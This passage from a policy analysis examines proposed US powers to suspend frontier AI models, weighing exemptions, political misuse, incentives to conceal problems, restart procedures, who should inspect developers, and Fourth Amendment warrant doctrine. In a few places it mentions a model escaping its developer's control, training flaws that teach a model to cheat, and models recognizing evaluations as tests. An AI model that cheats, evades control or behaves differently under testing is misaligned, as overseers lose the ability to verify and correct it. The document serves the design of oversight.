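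Some users, such as security teams that use the model to defend networks during an attack, might need an exemption. The FDA's import exemptions show how exemptions can go wrong when the agency keeps no complete list of them and does not routinely test the exempted products. Exemptions for an AI model should have an end date, and someone should monitor how people use the model until then.

### Rivals who do not stop

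Suspending one developer also sends its customers to competitors, which may be no safer. If the danger comes from a method the whole industry uses, an order against a single company mostly changes who creates the risk. The secretary could issue several orders, but would need evidence about each company's models. That is a reason to inspect all the leading developers regularly, so that officials do not know far more about one than about the rest.

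Voluntary restraint has the same weakness. According to Lau and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's commitment to slow down. Elon Musk of SpaceX's AI division and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Anthropic's appeal but did not announce similar commitments.

Foreign competition is a stronger objection, because an American order may not reach a developer whose staff and computers are in China. If the leading American company were four months ahead, a 45-day halt to its training would use up more than a third of its lead. Halting a single release would reduce the lead much less, since the company could continue research on other models. The objection is weakest when a model has escaped its developer's control or is easy to steal, because letting that model run does not give the country a secure lead.

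### Political misuse

The president can fire the secretary of commerce at will, and under the FRONTIER Act the secretary would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. The secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before finding that a model was dangerous, but could ignore the advice. The bill requires a technical assessment only for a final order, and only if the secretary has published relevant methods for assessing the risk. The public might not learn of a provisional order until later, because the bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A hostile official could therefore block a launch for several weeks on weak evidence, perhaps to punish a company or help its competitor.

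Congress would receive a copy of each provisional order within three days, and the company could challenge the evidence at a hearing. The company could also go straight to court if it thought the order violated its constitutional rights. Congress could reduce the danger further by requiring a technical assessment for every final order and publishing at least a short notice of each provisional one.

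The bill might also curb existing political pressure, such as the administration's informal demand for approval before a release. Under section 8, officials who restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have to follow the statutory procedure, and a developer could sue if they did not. But officials could try to avoid those limits by giving another reason for the restriction.

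Politics can also prevent a justified suspension. In September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", then signed a voluntary safety accord with industry leaders later that month. A secretary who works for a president with changing views may fail to use the power when it is needed. Giving the decision to officials with fixed terms would make it more consistent but less accountable to voters.

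### Would developers hide more problems?

Commercial pressure already gives managers a reason to ignore bad news. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. The threat of suspension could make managers even less willing to hear such warnings, or to run the tests that prompt them.

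Suppose, for illustration, that a suspension would cost a developer $500 million and that inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a problem the developer hides. Reporting the problem would cost the developer $500 million, while hiding it would carry an expected loss of 0.3 × ($500 million + *P*), where *P* is the penalty for concealment. A developer that cared only about money would report the problem only if *P* were more than about $1.17 billion. A single fine of $1 million a day would take more than three years to reach that sum.

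Officials could get the same result at lower cost by being more lenient with companies that report their own problems. If prompt reporting led to a partial order costing $100 million, and hiding the problem had an expected cost of $150 million, the company would do better to report even with no extra penalty. Officials could promise this treatment in a published policy and reserve full suspensions for concealment and for dangers that no partial order could contain. Raising the chance of detection, for example by protecting whistleblowers, would also encourage reporting.

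### Fixing the fault and restarting

The FRONTIER Act would require the secretary to lift an order once the developer met the stated conditions or the model no longer presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could apply at any time to have the order lifted and would receive an answer within 14 days. If the secretary refused, the developer would need substantially new facts to get a full review of another application.

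A developer would first have to make sure that every copy covered by the order had stopped, while preserving the weights, logs and surrounding software. Banning all internal use at this stage could be a mistake, because researchers may need to run the model to find out what went wrong. The secretary could allow such work on isolated computers and forbid all other use.

The time needed for a repair would depend on the fault. Fixing a leak in a test environment might take a day. If a flaw in training had taught the model to cheat, the developer might have to go back to a version saved before the flaw appeared, correct the training environments and repeat the run. It would also have to check other models trained in those environments for the same problem. If a repair takes several months, the order may need one or more renewals.

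Next, someone would have to check that the repair worked. If the developer trained the model on the same tests that exposed the fault, a better score might mean only that the model had learned those tests. Outside evaluators should use new tests and run them on the exact version the company wants to restart. To be 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than one in a thousand situations of a given kind, they would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Even then, they would learn little from the runs if the situations were unlike real ones or the model recognized them as tests.

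The developer could then restart in stages, first with a small group of its own staff, then with selected customers, and then with everyone else. Section 8 lets the secretary lift an order in part, so each stage could depend on results from the one before. Drug makers under consent decrees face outside audits for years after they reopen. The FRONTIER Act has no special period of supervision after an order ends, though a very large developer would still undergo its regular assessments.

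OpenAI decided for itself when to resume a large training run, and it did so on August 28. Four weeks later, as companies disclosed further break-ins, it paused training of its most capable models. The dates do not prove that it restarted too early, because the newly disclosed break-ins may have happened before August 28. Under a suspension order, OpenAI could have resumed only after meeting conditions that the secretary had set in advance, and inspectors could have checked whether it had met them.

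## Who would do the inspecting, and could they enter without a warrant?

Whoever checks that a developer has met the conditions for restarting a model needs to understand the model and should not depend on the company for money or a future job. Most people with the necessary skills work for the developers. The SAFE AI Act would have the government hire its own evaluators, while the FRONTIER Act relies on private assessors that the government licenses.

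### Government staff or private assessors?

| | Government inspectors | Licensed private assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The agency must recruit people who have worked at frontier labs | A few groups have experience, but too few for a whole industry |
| Pay | Lower than in industry, even under special hiring rules | Can be higher, with developers covering the cost |
| Speed | Hiring and training take time | Existing groups could start quickly, but the licensing rules take time to write |
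| Security clearance | Easier to arrange, though agencies still have to agree on what to share | Harder to arrange, and agencies may share less |
| Independence | Politicians may interfere, and staff may hope for jobs at the companies | Assessors may go easy on the companies that pay them |

Governments usually turn to private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as US agencies do when checking the security of cloud services. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on a proposal by OpenAI, Khan (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier labs, few enough for government staff to assess directly. Khan thinks this might be faster than building a private market from nothing, and it would avoid having companies pay the people who judge them. The workload could grow as developers train more versions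 and use more models internally, so Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors may be reasonable.

Bullock expects auditors who depend on developers for their fees to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. The new Illinois law has this weakness, because it requires audits but gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock thinks federal rules on conflicts of interest, licensing and minimum standards could prevent auditors from competing to be lenient. The regulator could also assign the auditors and pay them from a common fund, two of the changes in the Gujarat experiment that made pollution auditors more honest.

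A government inspectorate would have trouble recruiting. Khan notes that the expertise barely exists outside the labs, so the agency would have to hire from the companies it inspects. Special hiring powers can make recruitment faster, but they do not close the gap between government and lab pay. Some of the people hired would later go back to the companies. Rules could bar inspectors from cases involving a former employer and require them to wait before taking a job with a company they had inspected.

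Money need not be the main obstacle. An inspectorate with ten people for each of five developers, at $500,000 per person per year, would cost $25 million a year. That is two and a half times the current budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, but only a quarter of the $100 million a year in the draft Great American AI Act.

Inspectors might also need classified information, for instance to judge whether a model's advice would help somebody build a weapon. The government has this information, but Khan warns that the clearances and channels needed to share it with AI testers do not yet exist in usable form. Private assessors would need the same clearances.

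### The argument over whom to trust

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR, partly for their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

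Christiano had also recently left CAISI, so hiring government staff would not by itself solve the problem of a small, close-knit field. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been this small and close-knit, and that former lab employees are well suited to the work. Personal ties are a good reason to have a second team check findings, but excluding everyone with ties would leave very few people able to make them.

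Curi describes several alternatives. The defense contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients, and its head of AI complained that many evaluations measure only performance, not how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models. Those reviewers would have the skill, but they would be studying their competitors' secrets, and some observers thought the rivalry made the idea unlikely to work.

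Personal ties matter more when inspectors judge whether managers took a warning seriously than when they test a stored model, because a second team can rerun the test much more easily than it can repeat the judgment.

### CAISI and the White House

Government inspectors would be independent of the companies but might not be independent of politicians. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House from CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The three would report to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the planned move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

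The following month the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported that the White House arrangement was informal. According to the story (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026), the center had no permanent head and a budget about one-eighth the size of its British counterpart's. One director had lost the job within days of starting in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center had also stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

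Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Both could happen, since a well-funded center could still be pressured to keep its findings quiet. The reports do not show that anyone changed a result, but outsiders would struggle to tell while the center publishes nothing.

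The FDA is also subject to political influence, because the president chooses its commissioner. But a political appointee cannot later pretend that drug inspectors found nothing, because the company already has the inspectors' findings on Form 483. AI inspectors could leave a similar form with the company and send a copy to Congress.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act does little to build the office that would run it. The Under Secretary for AI Security appears in a single line of the bill's definitions. The earlier Great American AI Act draft included a budget and special hiring powers for CAISI, but this bill provides neither for the new office and does not mention CAISI. The office would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, assessors and incident reports while hiring its first employees. The Under Secretary would not need Senate confirmation, unlike the other under secretaries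 of commerce.

Bullock, writing about the earlier draft, also questioned whether the Commerce Department would prioritize the work, because Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical about AI safety. Bullock still saw value in creating the legal powers early, so that a more willing official could use them later.

### The warrant cases, from liquor to hotels

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and officials normally need a judge's warrant to search private property without consent. In 1967 the Supreme Court applied this rule to safety inspections of business premises. It then developed an exception for "closely regulated" industries, which Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases* traces through the cases.

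The exception to the warrant requirement began with alcohol. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a caterer's liquor storeroom after the owner refused to open it. The Court said Congress could authorize liquor inspections without a warrant, because governments had closely supervised the trade for centuries. But Congress had chosen to fine owners who refused, so the agents had no right to break in.

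*United States v. Biswell* (1972) extended the exception to gun dealers. An agent had inspected a licensed dealer's storeroom without a warrant and found two illegal rifles. The Court upheld the search, reasoning that "unannounced, even frequent, inspections are essential" to deter violations. It added that anyone who takes out a gun dealer's licence knows inspectors may come.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), a workplace safety inspector wanted to enter the back area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, and the owner asked for a warrant. The government argued that the workplace safety law let it inspect any covered business without one. The Court disagreed, because this would have turned a narrow exception to the warrant requirement into the general rule.

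*Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about a stone quarry, has the most helpful reasoning for anyone who wants to inspect AI developers. The Court upheld mine inspections without a warrant because the law set a regular schedule and clear safety standards. It also said the exception to the warrant requirement was not limited to long-regulated industries, because otherwise a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify, however carefully Congress designed the inspections.

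In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police had searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen cars. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for inspecting a closely regulated business without a warrant:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to achieve the law's purpose.
3. The law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners that inspections may happen, define what inspectors can search and limit their discretion over when and how.

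*City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) narrowed the exception again. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. It said it had only ever treated four industries as closely regulated: alcohol, guns, mines and junkyards. It said hotels did not belong on the list because running one does not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

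### Would an AI developer count as closely regulated?

Drug makers are not among the Court's four industries, but lawyers usually assume that the exception covers them. A federal appeals court took that view in *United States v. Jamieson-McKames Pharmaceuticals* (1981). The reasons are easy to see when drug makers and AI developers stand side by side:

| Test | Drug makers | AI developers in late 2026 |
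|---|---|---|
| Closely regulated industry | Congress authorized factory inspections in 1938 and made GMP enforceable in 1962 | Mostly new state disclosure laws, and no federal licence |
| Substantial interest | Protecting patients from dangerous medicines | Preventing catastrophes |
| Need to enter without a warrant | Staff can forge records overnight | Staff can delete logs in seconds, but inspectors could obtain a warrant in secret |
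| Substitute for a warrant | Section 704 requires reasonable hours and written notice, and limits what inspectors can see | No federal law sets such limits |

An inspection program for AI developers would easily meet the condition about the government's interest, but it would be harder to show that the developers are closely regulated. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary reviews of frontier models disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In August the National Law Review still wrote that AI companies faced few settled AI-specific rules but many possible investigators.

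The government has been less hands-off in practice. According to Bullock, it used export controls on June 12 to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which effectively forced the company to withdraw the model altogether. But an improvised order like that gives developers no notice that inspectors may enter their offices, and the Supreme Court relied partly on such notice in *Biswell* and *Burger*.

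If Congress passed a detailed inspection law, the government could rely on *Dewey* and compare frontier AI with nuclear power. Developers who have warned of catastrophe would find it hard to deny that their work is dangerous. A law limited to a handful of frontier developers would be easier to defend than one covering every company that uses AI. A developer could answer that most of its work is ordinary software development, and that the Court has not extended the exception to the warrant requirement since 1987.

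Lower courts have been more favourable to the government than the Supreme Court has, according to *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses*, a critical account by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. But they do not always assume that the exception applies. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a Kansas dog trainer challenged inspections of his kennel, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the case back for a decision on whether the business was closely regulated. The court also revived a claim that Kansas could not make owners give up Fourth Amendment rights to obtain a licence, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's summary. Congress therefore could not be sure that making consent to searches a condition of an AI licence would avoid the problem.

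Business groups would resist a wider exception. When the Supreme Court was considering *Patel*, Google filed a brief arguing that a judge should be able to review such searches beforehand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* objected to a district court's broad reading of the exception. The Buckeye Institute's *Amicus Brief in Johnson v Smith* (2023) went further and argued that searches under this doctrine violate the Fourth Amendment. It also argued that privacy is greatest when a business is in somebody's home. Many software engineers can work from home, so an inspection law that let officials enter employees' houses would be much easier to challenge than one limited to offices and data centers.

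Slobogin (2023) argues that when searches do not depend on suspicion of a particular person, the principles of administrative law can and should supply the safeguards that the Fourth Amendment requires. For AI, this would favor an inspection program that Congress had clearly authorized and that officials ran under published rules, applied equally to every developer.

### Keeping the surprise with a warrant

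Inspectors may not need the exception, because under *Barlow's* they can ask a judge for an administrative warrant without telling the company until they arrive. To get one, they can show specific evidence of a regulatory violation or show that they chose the company under a neutral plan, whereas police need probable cause to believe that they will find evidence of a crime.

A neutral inspection plan would be simple to write for five developers. The agency could visit each one three times a year, on dates a computer picks at random. A credible tip about an unlogged test machine would support a warrant for an extra visit. The main drawback is the time inspectors would spend preparing the warrant application, but the company would still not know they were coming.

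The lower standard for administrative warrants has limits. Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* describes a May 2025 decision in which a judge refused to issue one for a workplace immigration raid because the government had not met the standard for a criminal search. AI inspectors likewise could not use a routine inspection as cover for a criminal investigation.

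*Patel* (available from FindLaw) allows another way to demand records, provided a hotel owner can object to a neutral decision-maker before being penalized for refusing. If police suspect that someone will alter the register in the meantime, they can guard it until the hearing. An AI regulator could similarly order a developer to preserve data until its hearing, and check the data against hashes the developer had already sent.

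Warrants are a poor fit for continuous remote monitoring, since officials could hardly ask a judge each time they checked a log. A case from Maine may help the government justify monitoring without them. The state requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry GPS trackers, and the fisherman Frank Thompson sued, calling the tracking an unreasonable search. An appeals court ruled against him, relying on the warrant exception for closely regulated industries. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026 (Whittle, 2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear the case of a lobster fisherman*).

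The refusal does not mean that the justices agreed with the decision. Maine's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) also points out that Thompson had conceded that lobster fishing is closely regulated, whereas an AI developer would contest that claim about its own industry.

### Would private assessors need a warrant?

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so METR does not need a warrant to work in Anthropic's offices when Anthropic has invited it. The amendment could apply if a law forced developers to admit private assessors. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025) explains that a private party can become a government agent if it searches mainly to help the government. Some courts also ask whether the government compelled the search.

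Lu's reasoning concerned laws that would make cloud companies report on their customers' AI training, but it could also cover licensed assessors. If the Under Secretary demanded one of the FRONTIER Act's ad hoc assessments, a developer could argue that the assessor was in effect conducting a government search. Private assessors might therefore ease the government's staffing problem but leave the constitutional problem in place.

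Lu's article is among the legal scholarship closest to inspecting developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* instead covers police access to chatbot data and police use of AI. Both issues are relevant because a developer's records may include its customers' conversations. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, raised a similar concern about regulators who demand data from companies such as Uber and Airbnb, since much of that data is about individuals. An inspection law could reduce the problem by giving inspectors test logs and release records but requiring a separate warrant for customers' conversations.

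### Trade secrets

Developers might also object that inspections expose their trade secrets. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that copyright probably does not protect model weights, because a mathematical process, not a human author, produces them, and that patents cover few of the improvements that matter. Developers therefore rely on secrecy, and they lose their legal protection once a secret becomes public.

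The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that pesticide companies had given to the Environmental Protection Agency, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. It also held that if the law had promised to keep the data secret, the agency could not use it to approve a competitor's product without compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their formulas, although the two judges in the majority disagreed about why.

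xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used this argument against a California law that requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. In March 2026 a federal court declined to block the law, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secret. The company appealed.

The objection is much stronger against publication than against inspection. An inspector can read a developer's training methods under a duty of confidentiality, as FDA inspectors have long done with drug makers' secrets. Criminal penalties and on-site review would reduce the risk of a leak but could not remove it.

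Musser suggests that lawmakers prepare for such claims by creating an arbitration process for compensation, which would make a court less likely to strike down the whole law. He also suggests that they avoid promising permanent secrecy for what companies submit. The second suggestion could backfire in an inspection law, because developers would have more reason to resist inspectors who might publish what they saw. It might be better to promise secrecy for algorithms and weights but state that the agency may publish its safety findings.

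### Free speech

The First Amendment can protect companies from having to speak as well as from censorship. Lu explains that courts usually allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. The government could probably make a cloud company report how much computing power a customer used. Requiring it to judge whether the customer's model might be used maliciously would be harder to defend, because that judgment is partly opinion.

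For AI developers, this reasoning favors inspecting records over making companies write new statements. Records can show facts, such as how many times staff ran a test or when a manager approved a release. Requiring companies to publish an opinion about the chance of catastrophe is more open to legal challenge. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers California found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they moderated controversial kinds of content.

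Lu also argues that forcing a cloud company to write decryption tools would be compelled speech, because code can be expressive. A developer might make the same argument against having to write software that seals its logs. Lawmakers could respond by specifying which records the company must keep and letting it choose or buy the software. That would look much more like the ordinary record-keeping the government requires of many businesses.

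Officials could also violate the First Amendment by inspecting a company to punish it for criticizing the government. A random schedule would help prevent this too, because an official who wanted to single out a critic would have to depart from the schedule and explain why.

### Judges and inspections in the European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the list of closely regulated industries. Whether the AI Office needs a judge's permission to enter under Article 75a depends partly on national law, so the steps may differ between Dublin and Paris. The European Court of Human Rights has also held that the right to respect for the home can cover business premises. In *Delta Pekárny v. Czech Republic* (2014), it found that a surprise competition inspection had violated this right because no judge had approved it beforehand and the company had no effective review afterward.

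EU competition law gives national judges a limited role in authorizing inspections. Under Regulation 1/2003, if the European Commission needs a judge's authorization, the judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that any force would be neither arbitrary nor excessive. The judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary, which is a matter for the EU's own courts. If courts treat AI inspections the same way, a national judge would have less room to refuse entry than an American judge considering an administrative warrant. Neither procedure requires officials to warn the company first.
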